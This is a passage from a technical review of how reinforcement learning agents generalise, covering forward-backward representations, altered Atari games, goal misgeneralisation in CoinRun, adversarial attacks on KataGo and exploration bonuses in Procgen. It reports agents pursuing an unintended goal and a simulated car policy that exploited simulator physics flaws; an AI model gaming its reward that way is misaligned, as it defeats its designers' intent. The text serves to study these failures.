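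Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that this problem is general. In the version of FB where $B$ describes a state together with an action, an exact solution needs $d$ to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is six in the small grid and infinite in a continuous environment. With any smaller $d$, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. They also found no guarantee that training converges, because $F$ and the policy depend on each other. Their simpler variant learns the future visits of one fixed policy, then improves on that policy once. It scored 24% higher than FB on average across ten domains, two of which used images.

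Sparse rewards are especially easy to lose. Many related methods choose $z$ by least squares, which means they look for the $z$ whose implied rewards have the smallest average squared error. If only one state in a thousand is worth 1, a prediction of zero everywhere has an error of just 0.001. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that such a fit favours the low-reward majority. This resembles the reversion to a blind guess described earlier, except that here it happens to the goal. They proved that

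$$\text{loss in value}\le\|\Delta M\|_1\cdot\|\Delta r\|_{\infty},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the error in the reconstructed reward and $\Delta M$ is the difference between the visits of the chosen policy and those of the best one. A wrong reward is therefore harmless if it still sends the agent to the right places. Their method adjusts $z$ to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states while staying close to the least-squares fit. On one set of maze tasks it raised FB's success rate from 77.5% to 88.8%, though on another the rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. Average success rose for all five kinds of features they tested, with pixel observations as well as with direct readings of the body's position.

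In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) reach a similar conclusion for features that vary smoothly across the environment. Their error bound grows as the reward changes more sharply between neighbouring states, and a reward given only in a single goal cell is about as sharp as a reward can be. In a grid of four rooms, the policy built from five such features never reached the goal. A second policy reached it by running three of the learned behaviours in sequence, for six steps each, but this policy has to train on the new reward, so it is not zero-shot.

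Gaps in the exploration data cause a different error. In a test described in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, researchers deleted every leftward move from a maze dataset. FB overestimated the value of the missing moves and failed at both of its tasks, while a version that lowers its estimates for such moves completed both. Because the agent takes whichever action has the highest estimate, it tends to choose the overestimated ones. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, correct for this error after training. They use $F$ and $B$ to estimate how far a policy would stray from the data, then search for a task vector that earns reward without straying too far. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, instead learn the features by predicting the next state from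 recorded actions, which avoids guessing about untried actions. Their method still worked on data with poor coverage, where earlier methods did badly.

### When the dynamics change

All of this assumes a single set of dynamics. Suppose the training data come from many layouts of a building, and the agent observes only its own coordinates. One doorway near the goal is open in half of the layouts and bricked up in the other half. FB fits one $F$ to all the data, so it treats the doorway as if each push had a random 50% chance of working, and getting through would take two pushes on average. In a layout where the doorway is bricked up, the agent keeps pushing, even if there is an open door further along.

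Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, call this interference. When they trained FB on a single layout, most randomly drawn task vectors agreed on the best move from a given cell. When they trained it on a mixture, the vectors disagreed, and the resulting policy could be poor in every layout, including those in the training data. They also derived a bound on the loss in value,

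$$\frac{3R}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_k+\Delta\right),$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon_k$ is the worst error that remains when one pair of maps must fit $k$ environments, and $\Delta$ is the error from limited data and imperfect training. Adding an environment can never reduce $\varepsilon_k$, though the extra data may reduce $\Delta$.

Belief-FB addresses this by adding a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience. The network condenses a set of transitions (state, action, next state) into a vector $h$. It is trained to help predict next states, so it needs neither rewards nor layout labels. The forward map receives $h$ along with the task vector, so it can predict different futures for different layouts. A second version, Rotation-FB, also draws the training task vectors from a region around $h$, so that policies for different dynamics remain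 distinct.

The table gives scores in two of the four test environments. In Four-Rooms, the agent must reach goals in a grid whose walls and doors vary, and the score is the success rate. In Ant-Wind, a simulated four-legged robot walks in wind. Training uses 16 wind directions, and testing uses four others from a quarter of the circle that training left out.

| Method | Four-Rooms, seen | Four-Rooms, unseen | Ant-Wind, seen | Ant-Wind, unseen |
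|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.25 | 0.15 | 390 | 250 |
| HILP, another zero-shot method | 0.40 | 0.20 | 410 | 410 |
| FB with a label for each training environment | 0.90 | 0.10 | 780 | 50 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 740 | 640 |

Random actions scored 0.05 in unseen Four-Rooms layouts and 250 in unseen winds, so training gave plain FB no advantage in the new winds. Bobrin and colleagues describe their gain as up to twice the baseline return. That matches Belief-FB's gain over HILP in unseen rooms, but Rotation-FB did about three times as well as HILP there. The row with labels shows that an agent that is told exactly which training environment it is in does best in all of them but fails in new ones, because it can't interpret a new label.

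The proof covers only the $k$ environments that define the error, so the evidence for unseen dynamics comes from the experiments. In both maze environments, the agents received coordinates, not images. A camera might show a bricked-up door, but it would not show wind. Each agent was also first given a record of random exploration in the new environment, which made the test easier. Records shorter than a full episode of 100 steps gave poor results, and the researchers warn that random exploration may miss the important differences in a more complex environment.

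### Not knowing which level it is

When dynamics are hidden, the agent clearly lacks information. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can face the same problem even when the screen contains everything it needs. After an agent trains on a limited number of levels, many different rules for the game fit what it has seen. These rules may differ on a new level, so the agent may not know which ones apply there.

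They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden, and "epistemic" means that the hiding comes from a lack of knowledge. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training evidence and $P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})$ the probability of each possible environment $\mathcal{M}$ given that evidence. At the start of every episode, chance picks one environment from this distribution, and the agent must act without being told which. A policy's return in this game is

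$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is its return in environment $\mathcal{M}$. Ghosh and colleagues proved that this equals the return to expect at test time, provided that the probabilities assumed before training were right. The result therefore suits new levels from a known generator better than changes that nobody anticipated.

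Suppose a maze starts at a junction with two arms, each three moves long, and has an exit at the end of one of them. A pattern on the wall determines which arm has the exit. An agent trained on 200 such mazes, each with a different pattern, has memorised the correct arm for each pattern. It then sees a new pattern. Two rules fit the training mazes equally well, but for the new pattern one puts the exit on the left and the other puts it on the right. The agent can see the exit from a ledge next to the junction, and going there and back takes two moves. The exit is worth 1 at the start and loses 5% of its value with every move.

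| Strategy | Exit on the left | Exit on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay there | 0.86 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Go left, then try the right arm if necessary | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Look from the ledge first | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Looking first has the highest average, although it is not the best strategy in either maze. Training gave the agent no reason to learn it, because every pattern was familiar and visiting the ledge only wasted two moves. Looking first also requires memory, because the junction looks the same before and after the visit. If one arm were more than about 63% likely to be right, trying that arm first would be better than looking.

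Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an image-labelling game. A DQN had to name the clothing in a picture, lost a point for each wrong answer, and could try up to 20 times. On new images, it either answered correctly at once or repeated a wrong answer until it had used all 20 tries. Suppose two labels remain possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. An agent that keeps repeating the likelier label loses two points on average, while one that switches after a mistake loses 0.1. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, here 75% and 25%, and loses about 0.6 on average. The DQN's policy was optimal for the training images, where its first answer was always right.

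Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is a poor remedy, because randomness helps where the agent is uncertain and hurts elsewhere. Suppose a maze has ten forks in a row, and the exit lies after either ten left turns or ten right turns. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it, so it succeeds on half of its attempts. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, it would succeed on only 19%.

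Their method, LEEP, is designed to place the randomness accordingly. It trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each for straying from a combined policy, which favours any action that at least one of the four gives a high probability. On Procgen with 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on new levels of three games and matched it on a fourth. With only 50 training levels of the Maze game, PPO ended up worse than a random policy, and LEEP avoided that decline. Four policies only roughly represent all the environments that fit the evidence. LEEP also has no memory, so it could not learn to look from the ledge and then act on what it saw.

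The argument applies whether or not training used a reward, because any limited set of levels leaves some rules undetermined. Reward-free exploration can narrow the possibilities by covering more of each level, but the agent still needs a way to investigate a new level. Belief-FB keeps a memory of recent experience but relies on random moves to fill it. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, use the behavioral foundation model itself to generate exploration policies at test time, and treat the choice among them as a trade-off between gathering information and using it. However, their method searches for an unknown reward, while finding out whether a door is bricked up would require a policy that tries the door.

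## Game-playing agents tested in altered games

In 2016, Lake and colleagues predicted that a new colour or goal would ruin a trained Atari agent's play. Other researchers have since altered dozens of games, from ones that award points every few seconds to ones that give a single reward at the end. Agents have failed across that range, so frequent reward does not prevent the problem. Training on varied levels has helped more reliably.

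### One filled line in Amidar

Amidar is an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of lines, earns points for crossing each line segment the first time, and dies if it touches any of five enemies. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an editable copy of the game and trained an improved DQN on the normal version. When they filled in one segment before play began, the agent's reward fell about tenfold, even though the change put the player slightly closer to finishing the level.

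Most earlier tests had used situations that an agent could have met in training. In the "human starts" described earlier for Frostbite, for example, an agent might reach the same position by its own moves. But no sequence of moves in normal Amidar leads to a game that begins with a segment already filled, so an agent that plays well from there must be using something more general than its memory of that position.

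Witty and colleagues altered the game by removing up to four enemies, moving one enemy along its path, adding a line segment, filling one to four segments, or starting the player somewhere else. The agent did worst with filled segments and new starting places. It mostly stood still and often died without crossing a segment. It also overestimated its future reward in every kind of unfamiliar situation, while its errors in the normal game were small and evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. This could be because the agent fell back on an estimate typical of its training, which would be far too high if it then stood still.

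The researchers trained a new agent on each altered game to check whether the games were simply harder. These agents earned 77% of the normal reward with filled segments and 90% with new starting places, so both versions are learnable. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, so a low score on that version is weak evidence of poor generalisation.

Longer training raised the reward in the normal game but slightly lowered it in the altered ones. Some smaller networks did better than the original. Starting every training game with 50 random moves helped most, almost doubling the reward across all five changes. The scoring rule stayed the same, so the gain came from a wider range of starting situations. However, when the researchers changed how the enemies moved and retrained part of each network, the agents with random starts had no consistent advantage.

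### Making Atari games easier

If a change makes a game harder, a lower score is hard to interpret. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for changes that should make a game easier for people, or at least no harder. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. It can stop the cars in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, or line up Frostbite's ice floes and hold them still. It offers more than 224 variations of 33 games.

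The researchers tested six kinds of pixel-reading agent on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the normal games, for 200 million frames. For comparison, people played 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each person practised a normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and the altered version for 15 minutes each. The paper reports 128 participants in some places and 134 in another. The better figure is 128, because according to the appendix 160 people took part and 128 remained after exclusions.

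Blüml and colleagues measured the change in performance as

$$\frac{(M_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}|},$$

where $M$ is the player's score, $R$ is the score of random play, and "old" and "new" stand for the normal and altered games. A value of -100% means that the player has become no better than random play. In Pong, for example, the DQN's score fell from 19 to -15, while random play scored about -20.6 in both versions. The DQN's lead over random play shrank from 39.6 points to 5.6, a change of -86%.

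People improved on 13 of the 15 games but did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. The best pixel agent, IMPALA, was named after its training method and had a larger network than most of the others. It lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Nine of those losses are obvious from the raw scores. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 but a random player's score rose by more.

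The table gives average scores before and after eight of the changes.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite, floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing, player red | -3 → -1 | 92 → -2 | 99 → -1 | 94 → -3 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
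| Kangaroo, no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | -15 → -12 | 19 → -15 | 18 → -15 | 9 → 6 |

The prediction by Lake and colleagues held for some colour changes. PPO lost nearly all its points in Breakout when the paddle and ball were painted red, but its score went from 391 to 413 when all the bricks were painted red. An agent has to follow the ball to play, while the colour of a brick hardly affects where the paddle should go. So a colour change seems to matter most when it affects an object that guides the agent's moves.

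Some agents scored higher after the game was changed. When Blüml and colleagues held the flying enemies still in the shooting game StarGunner, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000, but PPO's fell from about 29,000 to 4,000.

The comparison with people has several weaknesses. The people all played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. They also learned from the sample instruction page for Freeway that the cars had stopped, while the agents had only the screen. With eight or nine people per game, the averages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for altered Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

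The people were also beginners. IMPALA lost about 75% of its performance in altered Breakout and still scored seven times as much as the human players. The study is good evidence that agents cope worse with change than people do, but it does not establish that agents play worse than people after the change.

### The Pong opponent that stops moving

Pong is the clearest example of how an agent can play well for the wrong reason. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can therefore learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which is a shortcut in the sense described earlier.

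HackAtari breaks the link by freezing the opponent whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball moves as before and stays visible, so an agent that tracks it should have no trouble. Five of the six pixel agents lost at least 70% of their lead over random play. IMPALA lost only about 10%, so its policy probably relies more on the ball.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) also trained agents directly on altered games in *HackAtari*, an earlier version of this work. A PPO agent trained on normal Pong scored 16.0 in that game but -12.6 against the opponent that freezes. An agent trained against that opponent scored 18.1. The altered game is thus at least as easy to learn as the normal one, and the first agent failed because of what it had learned. Similarly, PPO's score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 2,312 to 456 in a new maze, but an agent trained in that maze scored 2,228.

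Changing the game revealed the shortcut more clearly than looking inside the network. Researchers often look inside a network using importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect its output. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which one would also expect for an agent that doesn't use the shortcut. The maps do not show how the network uses the opponent's paddle.

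### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Agents might do better if they did not have to find the objects in the pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents, all trained with PPO, that receive the objects separately, either as shapes or as a list of types and positions.

These agents were much less sensitive to colour. This was expected for the one that received only the silhouettes of objects, since silhouettes contain no colour. Its Breakout score fell only from 259 to 256 when the paddle and ball turned red. In River Raid, a new colour scheme lowered its score only from 7,958 to 7,850, while the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 16,186 to 368.

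The silhouette agent also scored 12 against the Pong opponent that freezes, while ordinary PPO scored -15. But object information helped little with most other changes in how a game works. In Frostbite with still floes, the silhouette agent fell from 290 to 4. An agent can know where the objects are without knowing which of them matter, or what to do when they behave differently. The most robust agents, SCoBots, use decision trees over the properties of objects and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

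### When the frequent points disappear

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her baby while monkeys attack her, and she earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the baby. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but also removes the points for punching them, which trained agents had come to rely on. In this version, people more than quadrupled their score, while PPO and IMPALA agents scored nothing.

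When Delfosse and colleagues trained a new PPO agent on Kangaroo without enemies, it also scored 0. The same happened in Donkey Kong without the rolling barrels. The earlier agents' failures therefore don't necessarily show that they had learned the wrong goal. The researchers suggest that PPO never reached the end of the level during training, so it never received the reward for finishing. These versions are easier for a person who understands that the goal is to reach the top, but they provide only sparse reward to an agent that starts with random moves.

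Sparse reward can therefore stop an agent from learning a task at all, which is different from learning it and then failing when something changes. To study the second kind of failure, researchers need an agent that has already mastered a sparse-reward game.

### The moved coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and pits. The coin is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

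This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. The reward was correct throughout training, but getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent learned to go right.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) give the clearest figures in *CoinRun*. They trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that kept moving right with occasional jumps collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from avoiding enemies and pits. They also observed the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

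Langosco and colleagues used a different measure, so their rates are not directly comparable. They counted how often the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, and compared this with the rate for an agent that treated the coin as invisible. The trained agent did this slightly less often, so the coin may have had a small influence on it.

They also moved the coin in some of the training levels. Moving it in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. The effect of the 2% change is surprising because the agent had so little incentive to learn to seek the coin. Judging by the simple program's 55.50%, an agent that ignored the coin would still collect it in over half of the changed levels, so it would lose less than 1% of its total training reward. The coin remained the only reward, so the agent could learn the intended goal from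 a sparse signal once some levels separated the coin from the wall.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of the level. The agent then collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

A similar test in a maze was less encouraging, so the amount of variety needed in training may differ between games. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. As expected, it still ran to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

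### What did the agent learn to pursue?

The CoinRun agent may have learned to go right, or to head for the wall where the coin used to be. To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with an end wall it could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

PPO trains a policy and an estimate of future reward together, but the two had learned different things. The estimate was highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The policy still moved the agent through the wall and away from the place with the highest estimate. So a correct estimate of future reward would not guarantee a correct policy.

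To separate goal misgeneralisation from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward $R$, and the other is that it was following an arbitrary fixed rule $d$. The probability of the path under each explanation is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

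where $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each reward or rule. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average the larger of the two. In a small grid, a path straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting place had a probability of 7%. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

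Their Keys and Chests game suggests why sparse reward might encourage this kind of error. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key. Langosco and colleagues point out that the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, which may make collecting keys easier to learn as a goal. This is plausible, but they did not train a comparison agent that was also rewarded for collecting keys.

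The cue an agent prefers also varies between studies. One of their agents learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and then offered each agent pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, and a cross had the strongest influence of all. The two studies used different objects and agents, so neither preference is likely to be a general rule.

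The choices were nonetheless orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}.$$

An object with a one-point lead, for example, has a 73% chance of being chosen. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had not used to fit them. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had seen only one object at a time during it.

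Most of the agents were trained on two goals in sequence. After training on the second goal, they were still drawn to the features of the first, even when the two goals had nothing in common. If the goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and their preference for the second goal's new feature grew less. Retraining an agent on the right goal may therefore leave it partly drawn to the wrong one.

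### Attempts at a remedy

Moving the coin in some training levels works if someone has noticed that its position is a problem. Several researchers have looked for methods that depend less on spotting such problems in advance.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) change how training chooses its levels. If a mouse must find cheese that is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and each maze gives a reward of at most 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, but never perfectly, so it may produce such a mouse. The researchers proved that a policy like this can count as nearly optimal whenever the fraction of levels that expose it is no larger than the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates. The proof shows that training can produce such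 a policy, but the CoinRun result with 2% of levels shows that it does not always do so.

Their alternative uses regret, which is the reward that a policy $\pi$ misses in a level $\theta$ compared with the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. A second program looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that runs to the corner has no regret while the cheese is there and a lot when it is somewhere else, so the second program moves the cheese. If the agent gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of the levels.

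In grid-world experiments, current versions of this method misgeneralised less than ordinary training. The more advanced versions did best, but even they sometimes failed. The guarantee covers only levels that the second program can create, and it assumes that the reward is correct in all of them. The guarantee would not help if every available level had cheese in the corner.

Armstrong and colleagues instead let the agent gather images from 50 of the new CoinRun levels without any reward. Their company's method, ACE, compared these images with the training levels and produced two possible goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the end. A person picked the right goal by choosing between two pictures, and the agent then practised in the new levels with that goal as its reward. After this practice, it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals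 equally, with no person choosing between them, collected it in 65.42%.

This improves on 59.13%, but it is not a zero-shot result, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Unrewarded images can help reveal an ambiguity, which a small amount of human feedback can then settle.

If people can read an agent's policy, they may be able to tell before any test that it will fail in an altered game. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved that layout, but reading it showed that the agent had not learned the general task. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree. Large networks that work from pixels are much harder to read.

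### Go programs and unusual opponents

Go programs in the tradition of AlphaZero learn by playing against themselves, with a single win or loss as the reward at the end of a long game. KataGo, one of the strongest, also learns to predict the final score and who will control each point on the board, so its training signal is somewhat richer. It receives exact board positions rather than pixels.

In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though it was not good at Go in general. The opponent drew KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not treat the ring as in danger until it was too late to save it. A strong human player learned the technique and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's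 help.

KataGo probably failed because such rings rarely came up when it played against itself. As in CoinRun, great skill in familiar situations did not carry over to an unfamiliar one. But this test was much harsher, because the opponent had trained on a large number of games to find a weakness, whereas the coin was moved at random.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences against the attack: training on hand-made examples of it, training against a succession of new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but an attacker trained specifically against each one could still beat it. Most of the successful new attacks again involved rings. A defence that works against known examples may therefore leave the general weakness in place.

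### Simple and detailed rewards for a small robot car

None of these studies changes only how often reward is given in the same game. One robotics study appears to come closer, and its results seem to favour sparse reward. In *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and Eskandarian (2024) trained a small car on a simulated racetrack, using 170 distance readings as input rather than pixels.

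They compared two rewards. A shaped reward, which gives extra guidance towards the intended behaviour, gave the car points for speed and penalised collisions and driving close to the edge. The other reward, which they called sparse, was the square of the throttle setting, $R=T^2$, and an episode ended if the car hit the edge. With the shaped reward, the car kept too far from the walls. The simpler reward produced faster driving and better exploration than the shaped one.

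The car trained on the racetrack then covered 88% of a simulated field of trees and boulders that it had never seen. Two agents trained in the field itself, with a shaped reward and three times as much practice, covered 52% and 8%. This is impressive generalisation, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the reward, because the training environment was different too.

The car received the throttle reward at every step, and "sparse" here meant that the reward formula had few parts, so the result is also no evidence about rare rewards. It suggests that a detailed reward can teach habits that suit only the training environment.

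The simple reward had done best in simulation, but on the real car, the policy trained with it drove in zigzags. It had learned to swing the steering rapidly from side to side, which exploited flaws in the simulator's physics and did not work with real sensors and motors. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty of 2 whenever the steering went from one extreme to the other in consecutive steps. With the penalty, the car drove through a cluttered laboratory and a forest without further training.

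### General-purpose models in games they have not seen

Every agent described so far learned a single game or task. A general-purpose model, such as a current vision-language model, learns from a wide range of text and images before anyone asks it to play. Its training data may include text about ice floes, coins and kangaroos, and people can give it a new goal in words. Unlike the DQN and the CoinRun agents, it can also keep a record of its moves and their results, and change its strategy during play without any change to its weights.

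A fair test is harder to design for a model that has read guides to games such as Frostbite and Pong, because it is familiar with them even if it has never played. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, avoids this problem by using new turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. The score also depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so slow trial and error scores poorly.

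The foundation reported that people could solve all the games, while the leading models at the time of release scored below 1%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so that figure describes only the models of early 2026. The task also differs from an altered Atari game. A model in ARC-AGI-3 starts without knowing its goal, whereas the CoinRun agent had a well-practised habit that led it past the coin. A low score could come from poor exploration, misreading the screen, or applying the rules of a more familiar game, and the total alone does not show which.

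## Experiments that compare learning with and without reward

Almost all the agents that failed in altered games had been trained on a score, so those tests don't show whether training on the score caused the failures. Testing this would require training two agents on the same levels, one with the score and one without it, and then putting both in the same unfamiliar situation. A study of Procgen games comes closest to this.

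### Exploring a maze and solving it

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse earns a reward only by reaching a piece of cheese. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained one agent on this reward and another on a bonus unrelated to the cheese. Both learned from pixels with PPO.

The bonus pays the agent for reaching views unlike the ones it has already had. At each step, the training program shrinks the current frame to 21 by 21 pixels and compares it with the earlier frames of the same episode. The agent then receives

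$$r(s_t)=\log\left\|s_t-s_t^{k\text{-NN}}\right\|_2,$$

where $s_t$ is the shrunken frame, $s_t^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$-th most similar earlier frame, and the bars stand for the distance between the two sets of pixel values. The researchers set $k$ to 2. A frame at a distance of 20 from its second most similar predecessor earns 3.0, and one at a distance of 2 earns 0.7. A mouse that backs out of a dead end still earns something on the way, because only one earlier frame matches each step, but pacing up and down the same corridor soon stops paying. The sum of the bonuses estimates the entropy of the agent's visits, a measure that is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly over every place it can reach.

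The researchers then tested both agents on new levels and calculated the generalisation gap as a share of the training score. The table gives the gaps after training on 200 levels of each game.

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained for the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Exploring had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja. The explorer also explored well in Maze, where it earned over 90% as much as a program that always follows the wall on its right, a well-known way to cover a whole maze. It explored about 70% of the mazes completely.

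The right-hand rule also suggests why exploring might carry over so well to new mazes. One short rule applies to every maze, but the route to the cheese differs in each, and 200 routes are few enough for a network to memorise. Zisselman and colleagues offer a similar explanation, as an intuition and not a proof, that an exploring policy contains no information about where the rewards were in training.

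### How much the gaps can tell us

Each agent's gap is measured on its own objective, so the percentages are not directly comparable. In Maze, a trivial policy scores about 5 points out of 10. The reward-seeking agent scored 9.1 on its training mazes and 5.6 on new ones, so its lead over the trivial policy shrank from 4.1 points to 0.6, a loss of 85%. The equivalent correction for the explorer, subtracting the bonus that random wandering earns, would make its gap larger too.

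The explorer's gap also depends on $k$. In an appendix covering values of $k$ from 1 to 10 in Maze, the gap ranges from 7.7% to 19.7%. The gap at $k=2$ is 7.7%, compared with 1.7% in the main comparison. The appendix uses three runs and the main comparison four, so chance may explain some of the difference. Even the largest gap is only about half the reward-seeking agent's 38.8%, so it still seems that the explorer has the smaller gap, but the 1.7% figure seems unreliable.

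The two agents differed in more than their objective. Only the explorer had a memory, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because adding memory to the reward-seeking agent lowered its score on new mazes from 5.6 to 5.4. A more serious difference is that the exploration bonus arrives at every step, while the cheese provides one reward at the end. The result could therefore depend on how often the signal comes as well as on whether it concerns the task. The reward-seeking agent's gap was smallest in Miner, where it also earns points for diamonds along the way. That would fit the idea that sparse reward widens the gap, but Miner differs from the other games in many ways.

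Exploring does not solve the task, which is to reach the cheese. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and stops the bonuses, so the explorer learned to visit the whole maze while reliably avoiding the cheese.

The test levels were also new mazes from the same generator, so they were only weakly unfamiliar. The right-hand rule covers a whole maze only if all the walls connect, and a mouse that follows it can circle a free-standing block of wall forever. If the explorer learned something like this rule, it could fail in mazes from a generator that produced such blocks. Zisselman and colleagues do not settle whether exploring policies are less sensitive to changed dynamics.

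### Exploring only when in doubt

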